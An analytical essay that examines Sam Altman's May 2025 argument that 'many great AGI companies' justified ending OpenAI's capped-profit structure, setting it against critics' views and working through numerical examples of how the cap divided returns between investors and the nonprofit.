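# Sam Altman's "many great AGI companies" argument for dropping OpenAI's profit cap

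## What Altman wrote and how the profit cap worked

On 5 May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to employees that the company would replace its capped-profit structure with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He called this "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler". Under the capped-profit structure, which OpenAI had used since 2019, investors and employees could earn only up to an agreed limit. Altman wrote that this limit had suited a time when a single project seemed likely to dominate AGI, but that it no longer made sense "in a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

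Altman discussed dropping the profit cap in two sentences near the end of a long letter. OpenAI (2025) published the letter in a post titled *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, with an introduction by Bret Taylor, the chair of the board. Taylor's first point was that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business would keep that control. OpenAI had planned the opposite for months, so the headlines were about the reversal. Fortune's analysis that evening, *OpenAI's big reversal on its planned restructuring* (Oreskovic, 2025), covered control, dilution and Elon Musk's lawsuit but did not mention the cap.

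Most of the letter concerns access to AI. Altman recalled that many people at OpenAI in its early days imagined AGI as an oracle that would advise scientists and presidents, and thought only a few trusted people should have it. He now wanted to give everyone the tools, and expected that to require hundreds of billions of dollars and eventually perhaps trillions. The sentence about "many great AGI companies" comes later, between a paragraph on OpenAI's new legal form and one on the shares the nonprofit would receive.

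### From the 2015 charity to the 2025 letter

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory to build AGI safely and for humanity's benefit. A charity has no shareholders, so nobody could buy a stake in the laboratory. In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles that contains the definition of AGI given above. In it, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

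OpenAI (2019) said in *OpenAI LP*, its announcement of 11 March 2019, that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power, staff and AI supercomputers, and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. Altman later told the journalist Ezra Klein that OpenAI had first asked the public sector for funding and found no interest.

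OpenAI's answer was to create a partnership, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. The partnership employed most of the staff (about 100 people at the time) and could take in investors. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the partnership's obligation to the Charter came before their own returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision to pay investors.

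This arrangement, with changes to the cap, was still in force when Altman wrote his May 2025 letter. He had been considering a different structure since November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired him and took him back within days. The episode alarmed investors, and Altman then set out to make the company independent of the nonprofit's board, partly to reassure them, according to Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025). In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company became a more traditional business with uncapped shares, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*.

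In December 2024 OpenAI made public its plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would lose full control and hold a minority stake instead (ProMarket, *OpenAI abandons move to for-profit status after backlash*, 2025). Former employees and other charities petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, to block the plan. Musk was already suing OpenAI. After talks with both attorneys general and with what Altman called civic leaders, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control and announced the decision in the letter of 5 May.

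OpenAI kept the PBC from its December plan. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, has allowed PBCs since 2013, and two of OpenAI's rivals, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, had already chosen the form. OpenAI's version would differ from theirs because a nonprofit would appoint its directors.

The plan to end the cap may also have been carried over from the December plan, though OpenAI had not said so openly. Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose open letter was signed by former OpenAI staff and Nobel laureates, kept a table of the safeguards that the restructuring would affect. It lists the profit cap as "Rumored no" under the December plan and "No" under the May plan. So OpenAI first confirmed that it meant to drop the cap on the same day it restored nonprofit control, and the news about control largely overshadowed the news about the cap.

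### How the cap divided the money

The profit cap was a limit on one investor's total return, stated as a multiple of the sum invested. It worked in this order:

1. OpenAI and the investor agreed on a multiple before any money changed hands.
2. The investor paid in and received a claim on future profits. The Economist's *Smart money* (2023) calls these claims "profit-participation units" and notes that they came without ownership rights.
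3. OpenAI decided when to pay. It could reinvest every dollar of profit until the board judged that OpenAI had achieved AGI.
4. Once payments began, the investor collected a share of profits until the total reached the agreed multiple.
5. Everything that the stake would have earned beyond that point went to the nonprofit. These are the above-cap profits.

Suppose an investor puts in $10 million under a 100x cap. The investor can receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would have earned $5 billion without a cap, the investor gets $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $4 billion. If the stake earns $600 million, the investor keeps all of it and the nonprofit gets nothing. In general, if an investor puts in *I* under a cap multiple of *m*, and the stake would earn *R* without a cap, the investor receives the smaller of *R* and *m* × *I*, and the nonprofit receives the rest.

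So the cap was worth something to the nonprofit only if OpenAI did extraordinarily well, in which case it was worth a great deal. OpenAI's leaders publicly took that possibility seriously. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that, if successful, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. Altman told Klein in 2021 that with a powerful AI the cap would be "somewhat trivial to hit".

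A speaker from OpenAI explained the profit cap at Stanford by comparing the company's equity to a bond, in a talk published as STVP's *Corporate structure for AI companies* (2024). A bond's debt ends once it is paid off, and OpenAI's obligation to its investors was similarly finite, while a normal company's is infinite. The comparison applies only to the maximum payout, because a company that issues a bond has to repay it, whereas OpenAI promised no minimum and told investors to think of their money as close to a donation.

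### There was never one 100x cap

OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it negotiated the profit cap separately with each investor. The cap was 100 times the investment for the first round only, a multiple OpenAI described as "commensurate with the risks in front of us", and it expected lower multiples in later rounds as the risk fell. Accounts of OpenAI often describe a single 100x cap instead. Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column, published two days after the letter and republished by Advisor Perspectives as *OpenAI can not have money both ways* (2025), refers to OpenAI "removing its 100x cap on profits".

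Two years later, when Klein mentioned a cap of 100x in his interview with Altman, *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power* (2021), Altman corrected him: "It's come down every time we've raised more money." He said it was in "single digits now". Altman almost certainly meant the terms for new investors, since the first round's multiple was already in writing. OpenAI did not publish the individual multiples, so this remark is the best public evidence of how far they fell.

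The difference affects how much the nonprofit stood to gain. Here is the same $10 million stake, with the same $5 billion of uncapped earnings, under three different caps. The third is what a 100x cap would have become after five annual increases of 20%. OpenAI reportedly introduced these annual increases later.

| Cap | Most the investor can receive | What the nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| 9x | $90 million | $4.91 billion |
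| 100x | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| 249x | $2.49 billion | $2.51 billion |

The same point applies to Olson's discussion of SoftBank, the Japanese technology group. SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to invest $30 billion, and Olson found it hard to picture a 100-fold return on a stake bought so late and at so high a price. That return would be $3 trillion. Under a 9x cap, though, SoftBank would have reached its limit at $270 billion, still an enormous sum but much easier to imagine for a company that investors already valued at $300 billion. Nobody outside the deal knows what multiple, if any, SoftBank accepted. If it was similar to those Altman described in 2021, the cap could realistically have limited returns for the newest investors as well as the earliest.

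Olson thought that the $300 billion valuation might put some of the earliest investors near their 100x cap. A reader commenting on Garrison Lovely's analysis of the letter, *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* (2025), argued that the first investors had already reached it if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019. That doesn't follow, because each new funding round shrinks earlier investors' share of the company, so their stakes grew more slowly than the valuation did. The cap also applied to what OpenAI actually paid out, whereas a valuation reflects what investors paid for a claim on future profits.

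The Economist reported in September 2023 that OpenAI had loosened the cap to attract investors, basing it on an annual rate of return, and that the company would not confirm the maximum rate. Another Economist article from 2023, which the same reader quoted under Lovely's post, said the cap would rise by 20% a year starting in 2025.

Compounding makes this a large concession. After five increases, a cap of 100x becomes 100 × 1.2⁵, or about 249x. It doubles in a little under four years and passes 1,000x at the thirteenth increase. If the first increase came on schedule, the first-round cap already stood at 120x when Altman wrote the letter. Under a fixed cap, any investment that kept growing for long enough would eventually send money to the nonprofit. With the cap rising 20% a year, only an investment that grew faster than that would do so, and a stake that gained 15% a year would move further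 from the limit every year.

The cap that Altman proposed to drop in May 2025 was therefore weaker than the one OpenAI had announced in 2019, at least for first-round investors. There is too little public information to tell whether it was also weaker for later investors, because a single-digit multiple that rises by 20% a year stays fairly low for years. For example, 9x becomes about 22x after five increases.

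### What the letter left open

Altman wrote in the same letter that the nonprofit would continue to control the PBC, so the sentence does not mark the end of nonprofit control over OpenAI. Taylor told reporters that day that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, and that at first they would probably be the nonprofit's own board members.

Altman also didn't list the existing caps, estimate the above-cap profits that the nonprofit would forgo, or give a price for those profits. He wrote that the nonprofit would become "a big shareholder", with a stake that independent financial advisors would support, but he didn't give its size, and Taylor declined to tell reporters how big it would be.

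Readers had to infer from the phrase "normal capital structure" that returns would be unlimited, because Altman did not say so explicitly. Olson thought the wording "almost certainly" meant unlimited returns. Lovely took it to imply that OpenAI would change the caps, and predicted that it would remove them. The Associated Press report of the same day, however, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025), lists the removal of the cap among the planned changes. It also quotes Altman telling reporters that easier access to capital would help OpenAI with acquisitions "and other normal things companies would do". OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, and its *Our structure* page now describes conventional equity in which all stockholders share proportionally in any increase in value.

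In the letter, Altman did not say which companies he counted as "great", or when one dominant effort had stopped looking likely. The only other AGI developers he named were Anthropic and xAI, as examples of companies that had become PBCs. He also did not explain why the number of companies building AGI should affect how much an investor in one of them may earn.

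## OpenAI's case for replacing the cap with ordinary stock

Altman's sentence has a premise, that there are now many great AGI companies, and a conclusion, that the capped-profit structure no longer makes sense. The most natural way to connect the two is with an argument about competition:

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. A company that dominated AGI alone could earn enormous profits. | Inferred; Altman wrote only of "one dominant AGI effort" |
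| 2. The profit cap would pass most of those profits to the nonprofit, and so to the public. | The terms of the cap since 2019 |
| 3. There are now many great AGI companies. | Altman's letter |
| 4. Rivals drive prices down, so customers keep most of the value that AGI creates. | Inferred |
| 5. Investors' returns then rarely reach the caps, and the nonprofit gets little from them. | Inferred |
| 6. The cap still makes it harder to attract investors and staff. | Altman hinted at this by calling the structure "complex"; OpenAI's lawyers argued it ten days later |
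| 7. OpenAI should switch to ordinary stock. | Altman's letter |

The lower the cap, the more competition this argument requires. Suppose a $10 million stake would earn $5 billion if OpenAI dominated AGI. Under a 100x cap, competition would have to wipe out 80% of those earnings before the nonprofit's share fell to zero. Under a 9x cap, it would have to wipe out more than 98%. If rivals cut the stake's earnings to $500 million, still a 50-fold return, the nonprofit would get nothing under the 100x cap but $410 million under the 9x cap. The argument is therefore much stronger for the investors of 2019 than for later ones, whose caps Altman had put in single digits by 2021 and who supplied most of the money.

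Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. In a January 2023 memo, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion total, or about seven times the investment. A 100x cap would not limit a return of that size, but a single-digit cap easily could.

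Altman's sentence also has a simpler reading, which needs only steps 3, 6 and 7. When several companies are trying to build AGI, investors and researchers can choose between them, and a company that limits their returns will lose some of them to companies that don't. On this reading the cap might still be worth a great deal to the public, but OpenAI can't be the only company that has one. Dropping the cap costs the public little if competition shrinks everyone's profits, but it could cost the public a large sum if OpenAI is only matching its rivals' terms. Altman's wording fits either reading, but OpenAI's lawyers later argued only for the simpler one.

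### The cost of AI for everyone

Altman also gave reasons for changing OpenAI's structure that he did not tie to the cap. Serving everyone, he wrote, could take trillions of dollars, and OpenAI could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted, so it had to limit usage and run its systems slowly. Fortune (2025) reported that he told reporters the same day that demand was far higher than OpenAI had expected, and that a PBC would be "a more understandable structure" for a company of its scope.

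Raising trillions would weaken the cap, though Altman didn't explain how. The cap limits investors' returns to a multiple of their investment, so the total they can collect grows with the amount they put in. If OpenAI raised $1 trillion under a uniform 5x cap, investors could collect $5 trillion before any above-cap profits reached the nonprofit. An ordinary shareholder has a claim on the company's value from the first dollar and can sell some shares long before the company pays out any profit. Taylor (2025) made a version of this point in *Built to benefit everyone* when OpenAI completed the recapitalization, writing that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This seems to me one of the better arguments for ordinary stock, though it concerns when the nonprofit gets its money and does not depend on how many AGI companies there are.

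Altman also wanted to put AGI in everyone's hands, which he called "democratic AI". He wrote that OpenAI wanted to release very capable models openly and give users wide freedom in how they use its tools. But the cap governed how profits were divided and never restricted who could use ChatGPT. A company can sell to everyone while a few shareholders collect the profits. Broad access supports dropping the cap only if OpenAI needs uncapped investment to pay for it, so this reason depends on the claim about funding.

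### What OpenAI told California's attorney general

The evidence for that claim is in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, a letter that OpenAI's lawyers Ann O'Leary and William Savitt sent to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 15 May 2025. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta in April to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and the letter defended the new plan.

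OpenAI's lawyers described the cap's removal as a response to a funding problem the company had faced before. Its founders had thought that donations would be enough, but GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. The capped-profit structure let OpenAI raise money from investors, but by 2025 its rivals were spending on a much larger scale. The lawyers wrote that Musk had raised more than $12 billion for xAI, that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year, and that Google had committed $75 billion. These companies were also offering researchers lucrative pay packages.

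They added that OpenAI's structure "does not offer employees or investors traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds as a result. Those who did invest had done so on the condition that OpenAI change its structure in the near term.

O'Leary and Savitt did not single out the profit cap as what drove investors away. The structure had other features that an investor might dislike. OpenAI told investors that it had no obligation ever to make a profit, their claims came without ownership rights, and the nonprofit's board had shown in 2023 that it was willing to fire the chief executive. The lawyers also didn't argue that competition had made above-cap profits unlikely. Altman's argument depends most on that claim to show that the public would lose little if the cap were dropped.

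Garrison Lovely, who obtained the letter and reported on it in his newsletter Obsolete, thought the claim about reluctant investors directly contradicted a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's October 2024 round was "oversubscribed", meaning investors offered more than OpenAI sought. Both could be true, since many investors can decline a round that others are eager to fill. Still, if Bloomberg was right, the structure had not stopped OpenAI from raising what it sought in that round. The lawyers also had a strong reason to stress the harm the old structure was doing, because they were writing to an official who could block their client's plan.

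### What investors demanded

The claim that investors attached conditions is better supported. According to Lovely, SoftBank could take back $10 billion of its $30 billion if the restructuring did not go ahead. Another $6.6 billion from late 2024 would have turned into debt, so at least $16.6 billion depended on the change. Lovely put the total that investors could reclaim in the "tens of billions". Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Taylor testified there that SoftBank and Thrive Capital, another large investor, had made the restructuring a condition of their investments, JBizNews reported.

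None of this shows which part of the restructuring the investors cared about, but OpenAI's reversal in May 2025 is a rough test. SoftBank agreed to its investment terms in March, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control. In May, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control but still promised ordinary stock. SoftBank reaffirmed its commitment within days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025), and SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that "nothing has really changed".

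So SoftBank apparently did not need the nonprofit to give up formal control. It may have wanted unlimited returns, or a more familiar kind of share. Lovely suggested a third possibility, that investors were content because a PBC's directors must consider shareholders' interests, whereas OpenAI's old operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. If investors cared about unlimited returns, they must have thought their returns could exceed the caps, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition had made the caps irrelevant.

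Altman's testimony offers only limited support for removing the cap. He told the court that OpenAI could not have raised enough money without becoming a for-profit business, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). That explains why OpenAI took investors, but not why it had to remove the cap, because it had already run a for-profit business under a cap for six years. Altman also defended the outcome, saying that no other course open to him would have put $200 billion into a nonprofit, according to *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*.

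OpenAI's fundraising since the change fits its account, though only loosely. The company closed a $122 billion round in spring 2026, according to a longform.social summary of an Ars Technica trial report. That is about four times SoftBank's commitment of the year before. I doubt the new stock explains most of the difference, because investors had also grown more enthusiastic about AI in general. Ordinary stock removed one obstacle to raising money but did not guarantee it, since investors can lose that enthusiasm. By the end of October 2026, OpenAI had cut the target for its next round by $10 billion, to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI companies (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, citing the Financial Times).

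### "Many great AGI companies" or "a few powerful individuals"

Altman cited a world with many great AGI companies as a reason to drop the profit cap. Ten days later, the lawyers O'Leary and Savitt argued to Bonta for the same change, warning of a "serious, practical risk" that AGI would end up "in the hands of a few powerful individuals and entities".

The two statements are compatible if they refer to different times. There are several contenders now, but if OpenAI can't raise enough money, it will fall behind and fewer will remain. On this reading, OpenAI's fundraising helps keep the field competitive. The lawyers were also worried about what kind of company would win. They described the "few hands" as for-profit companies without a charitable mission, so five such companies could still fit that description, even though five is many compared with one.

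This reading resolves the contradiction in OpenAI's position, but it weakens Altman's premise. If the existence of many AGI companies depends on one company's next funding round, it is a poor basis for assuming that no company will ever dominate. The reading also fits the simpler version of his argument better than the longer one. A company in danger of falling behind has an obvious reason to match its rivals' terms, but much less reason to be confident that profits will never exceed the cap, since those profits would be largest in the situation its lawyers were warning about.

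### How many rivals OpenAI had in 2026

OpenAI had several large competitors. In its June 2026 commentary *OpenAI joins IPO parade*, the analyst firm Constellation Research expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to seek valuations of $1 trillion or more when they went public. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI earlier in the year, was going public the same week. Google and Meta could fund their AI work from their other businesses. Chinese competitors relied heavily on open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers.

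The open-weight models may matter more to Altman's argument than another rich American rival would. If a customer can run a model that is nearly as good for very little money, the leading companies can't charge much more for theirs, except for work where a slightly better model is worth a lot. Open-weight models had let China keep up with Silicon Valley at very low cost, according to 凤凰网科技's *奥特曼：担心AI落入少数强权之手 有些人过于紧张* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Business Insider story. This is the best support I can see for the idea that rivals will compete profits away.

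Funding was much more concentrated than the word "many" suggests. According to figures OpenAI's lawyers gave Bonta, Meta and Google together planned to spend up to $140 billion in 2025. xAI, one of the world's best-funded start-ups, had by then raised a total of less than a fifth of Meta's budget for that year. Constellation Research thought OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to the stock market because there is "only so much capital to go around". A field that costs tens of billions of dollars a year to stay in will probably have a handful of leading companies. That may be enough for fierce price competition, or each may make very large profits.

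Investors seem to be betting on large profits. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to roughly $852 billion by the time of the trial, while its rivals were also growing. People who expected competition to eliminate the profits from AGI would not value two competing developers at around $1 trillion each. These valuations are only forecasts, though, and they can change, as the October sell-off showed.

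Another problem with counting companies today is that many can compete to build AGI even if only one wins. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified in the Musk trial that "whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage", and that its lead over the others would keep growing, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Altman's premise is about how many companies are trying to build AGI, while the cap was mainly meant for the profits that would follow if OpenAI succeeded.

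Russell's prediction could be wrong. Rivals might copy the first AGI within months, as they have copied earlier advances, and then prices would fall quickly. But Altman himself expects a development that could make a lead grow. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted that AI systems doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years. If they are right, the company with the best such system could use it to build a better one before its rivals catch up. Several companies could do this at once, and then the outcome would depend on how far apart they were when they started.

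### Altman's later warnings about concentrated power

Altman has warned about concentrated power more often since he dropped the cap. He and Pachocki published their post at about the time OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed to go public, as Fortune (2026) reported. They wrote that they did not want power concentrated among "a few companies, governments, or individuals", and that distributing it broadly would make society more resilient. They also called for an international organization that could coordinate leading AI efforts and make it possible to slow development when needed.

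In August Altman said on David Senra's podcast that he worried about a few companies, models or people controlling AI. His alternative gave TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* its title. He also worried that AI might escape human control, and argued that fear of this could bring about the first danger, because people who feel they must protect the world may ask everyone to give up a lot of freedom in return for safety. 凤凰网科技 took this as a probable reference to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and noted that Anthropic was the only major AI company that had not signed a July letter supporting open-weight models. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that Altman named the same two dangers again in September, when he also welcomed a federal framework for AI safety.

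These warnings are consistent with what he wrote in May 2025 if he thinks many companies are competing now but this could change. But they show that he still regards concentration as a serious possibility, more than a year after he cited the number of AGI companies as the reason to drop the cap. In the June post, he and Pachocki wrote that a good future can't be one in which a few institutions control "most of the capability and most of the upside". On capability, they proposed affordable access, open ecosystems and public oversight. On the upside, they wrote that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity AI creates, but they did not mention the profit cap or propose another limit on what investors can earn.

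## The critics' case that a safeguard was lost

Garrison Lovely found a contradiction in Altman's argument on the day the letter came out. If competition has made trillion-dollar profits unlikely, investors will almost never reach their caps and have no reason to want them removed. But investors had reportedly pushed OpenAI to remove the caps. Lovely inferred that they saw a real chance of earning more than the caps allowed.

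Lovely also saw that Altman's premise affected how much OpenAI would have to pay the nonprofit for the change. The less likely above-cap profits are, the less the nonprofit loses by giving them up, and the less compensation it is due. OpenAI's investors therefore stood to gain if regulators accepted that many companies would compete in AGI, whether or not that was true.

An investor can want the cap removed while thinking it will probably never matter, so the contradiction is weaker than it looks. Suppose an uncapped $10 million stake has a 95% chance of earning $30 million and a 5% chance of earning $1 billion. Its expected value is $78.5 million. A 9x cap would limit the larger payout to $90 million, lowering the expected value to $33 million. The cap would therefore remove more than half of the stake's expected value, even though the investor has only a 5% chance of reaching it.

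But this does little to support Altman's case, because profits above the cap can be unlikely and still be worth a lot. If the cap is removed, the investor gains $45.5 million and the nonprofit loses the same amount.

OpenAI itself cited complexity, telling a court that its capped interests were "less familiar" to investors than its rivals' shares. Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted the passage in its April letter to the attorneys general. Complexity could put off even an investor who never expects to reach the cap, because the investor has to work out what a claim is worth when its limit may rise every year and the board decides when to pay. A later buyer has to do the same work again.

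Lovely doubted that complexity bothered investors more than the cap itself. Public statements don't show which mattered more. *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who thought SoftBank had insisted on both an end to the caps and shares in the new PBC.

OpenAI could have tried to replace the partnership and its unusual claims while leaving above-cap profits with the nonprofit, for example by issuing PBC shares whose terms limited total payouts. Investors might have refused such shares when they could buy unlimited ones in a rival, but then they would have been objecting to the limit, as Lovely suspected. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to request all of OpenAI's internal analyses of what above-cap profits were expected to be worth. Those would be much better evidence than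 investors' public statements, because they would show whether OpenAI itself thought the cap no longer mattered.

### How much competition makes a cap pointless

The pseudonymous commentator roon supported Altman's account of the cap's history, writing that the cap came from a time when people expected AGI development to be "more singular than it actually is" and that there were now many players. Mowshowitz replied that a cap makes sense even without a single winner, as long as there is an oligopoly, meaning a market with a few companies that are each large enough to matter.

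To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose AGI developers together earn $20 trillion in profits and split them equally, and OpenAI's investors and employees can collect at most $500 billion under their caps.

| Companies sharing the profits | OpenAI's profits | What the nonprofit receives above the caps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 trillion | $19.5 trillion |
| 5 | $4 trillion | $3.5 trillion |
| 20 | $1 trillion | $500 billion |
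| 40 | $500 billion | Nothing |

With five companies instead of one, the nonprofit loses most of its windfall but still gets $3.5 trillion. The caps become irrelevant only at 40 companies, though price competition can make them irrelevant with far fewer. If five companies undercut each other until their combined profits fall to $2 trillion, each earns $400 billion and the nonprofit gets nothing above the caps. So Altman's argument works only if the companies compete hard on price, but "many great AGI companies" describes only their number and quality.

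Mowshowitz accepted that a cap is pointless under perfect competition, where companies sell interchangeable products and none has the power to raise prices. But he added that it does no real harm there either, because competition already limits profits. This is mostly right, though a complex and unfamiliar structure can put off investors even if the cap never reduces their returns.

Roon also suggested that people should discuss when Nvidia, which makes the chips AI companies depend on, will need a profit cap. If most of the profits from AI go to a chipmaker, a cap on OpenAI will apply to little of that money. That is a weak reason to remove the only existing cap, though it may be a reason to cap other companies' profits too.

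Mowshowitz was open to OpenAI dropping the cap. He thought the old structure had made the company "far less investable", which forced it to give away more of itself to investors who wanted to maximize profit. He called ordinary stock potentially "a fair compromise" for better access to capital, provided the nonprofit kept control in practice, received a share of profits that matched the value of its old claim, and spent the money on its original mission. When OpenAI completed the recapitalization in October, he judged in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had received far too little.

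His position is easier to defend than Altman's because it does not depend on a forecast about competition. Altman's premise that competition makes above-cap profits unlikely matters mainly if the nonprofit gets less than a fair price for them.

### The reasons OpenAI gave for the cap before 2025

Altman wrote in 2025 that the capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate. OpenAI gave different reasons when it introduced the cap in 2019. It wanted to raise money and attract staff with something like start-up equity, and it wanted "most of the value" it created to benefit everyone if the company itself succeeded. The announcement did not mention how many other companies might also succeed.

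However, OpenAI already expected that it might have rivals. In the same announcement, it wrote that it would be willing to merge with an organization that shared its values to avoid a competitive race, even if investors received nothing.

Altman came closest to his 2025 explanation in an earlier interview, when he said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". (A light cone is everything a signal sent from here could ever reach.) Not For Private Gain dated the remark to 2020, but its footnote appears to point to a video from May 2019, two months after OpenAI introduced the cap. Altman was clearly already worried about one company capturing everything, so he did not invent the idea of a dominant effort in 2025. OpenAI's founders had a similar fear about Google in 2015, when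 its subsidiary DeepMind led the field.

By March 2023 Altman had come to expect "many AGIs in the world", and he thought that was good. When Lex Fridman asked in an interview that month how OpenAI would out-compete companies such as Google, Apple and Meta, Altman gave this as the reason it didn't have to. He then said that because of its unusual structure OpenAI had no "incentive to capture unlimited value", and that he worried about the people who did, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*.

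Later in the interview, Fridman returned to the subject, and Altman told him that OpenAI had raised money as a capped-profit company because it needed "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much". Altman agreed that AGI could make far more than 100 times an investment, and said he was "a little afraid" of how the incentive to create and capture unlimited value might affect other companies. When Fridman suggested that Altman might be the person who created AGI, Altman answered that there would be many teams.

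Two years before the May 2025 letter, Altman already expected many AGIs and still defended the cap, which is the strongest historical evidence against his 2025 explanation for dropping it. He was treating the cap as a limit on OpenAI's own incentives, which can be bad however many rivals it has. By May 2025 his forecast had barely changed, but OpenAI needed far more money.

Altman also defended the cap two months after the interview, in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*. He listed it among OpenAI's "key economic and governance provisions" and told senators that "binding legal commitments" limited the profits of investors and employees, and that the nonprofit would keep everything else for the benefit of humanity. Both reasons for the cap, limiting those profits and reserving the rest for humanity, apply even without a single dominant company. Not For Private Gain later asked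 what had changed between that testimony and September 2024 to turn OpenAI's safeguards into obstacles.

OpenAI had left itself room to change the structure, though. It wrote in 2019 that it hoped the arrangement would last until its mission was complete, but added that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". In the next sentence it committed to the mission "regardless of how the world evolves". Not For Private Gain quoted that commitment in its April letter but replaced the sentence about updates with an ellipsis, which makes the 2019 promise look firmer than it was. OpenAI had never promised to keep the cap forever, only to keep the mission, so anyone defending the cap has to argue that removing it harms the mission.

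### The cap and the Charter

The profit cap is a "Charter-era safeguard" only in a loose sense. OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, when it was still purely a charity with no investors, and introduced the cap eleven months later. The Charter contains no limit on profits, so dropping the cap did not break any specific promise in it.

Critics connect the cap to the Charter's broader commitments. OpenAI promised to use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also expected to need substantial resources, and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could get in the way of broad benefit. The cap was one way to keep those promises after OpenAI took on investors. It limited what investors could gain from putting profit first, and it directed any returns above the cap to a nonprofit with a duty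 to the public. However, the cap alone would not have spread power very widely, because a small nonprofit board would have decided how to use the money.

Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and led the Not For Private Gain campaign, regarded the cap and the stop-and-assist commitment as separate safeguards. The campaign's April 2025 letter asked the attorneys general to preserve both. In a follow-up letter in May, Hedley and four co-signatories wrote that abandoning both the caps and the nonprofit's claim to own AGI would transfer "potentially extraordinary future wealth and power from the public to OpenAI's investors".

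But in their follow-up letter, the critics did not ask for the cap to be restored. All their concrete proposals aimed to keep a legally enforceable duty to put the mission first, which they considered more important. They even suggested that OpenAI could simplify its capital structure while protecting the mission. They seriously objected to losing the cap, but they might have accepted a deal without it if OpenAI had met their other demands.

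Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, also cared most about who controlled OpenAI. He called the decision to keep the nonprofit in charge a win for the public, and regretted that OpenAI had made it only under pressure from the public and the attorneys general. His reply to the announcement did not mention the cap. In a court declaration the month before, he had concluded that OpenAI used the Charter as a "smokescreen" that attracted idealistic staff without restraining the company. If he was right, the Charter's general promises meant little without enforceable terms. The profit cap was one of the few terms that investors had signed.

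### Why more rivals make a race more dangerous

OpenAI's Charter warns that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. A dominant company can delay a release for more testing without losing its lead, but when several companies are close together, any delay may let a rival get ahead, so all of them have a reason to hurry. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the dangers that could lead the company to change how it releases its systems.

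The many AGI companies Altman describes make it less likely that one group of investors will capture everything, but they also make a race more likely. If the cap was partly meant to weaken OpenAI's incentive to race, new rivals were a reason to keep it.

The cap could weaken that incentive by limiting how much investors would lose if OpenAI stopped. For example, an investor might hold a $10 million stake that, uncapped, would earn $5 billion if OpenAI reached AGI first. Under a 9x cap, the investor would lose at most $90 million if OpenAI stepped aside for another project. With ordinary stock, the investor could lose $5 billion and would have a much stronger reason to fight the decision. The nonprofit would also lose money if OpenAI stopped, but its mission allows it to count another project's success as its own.

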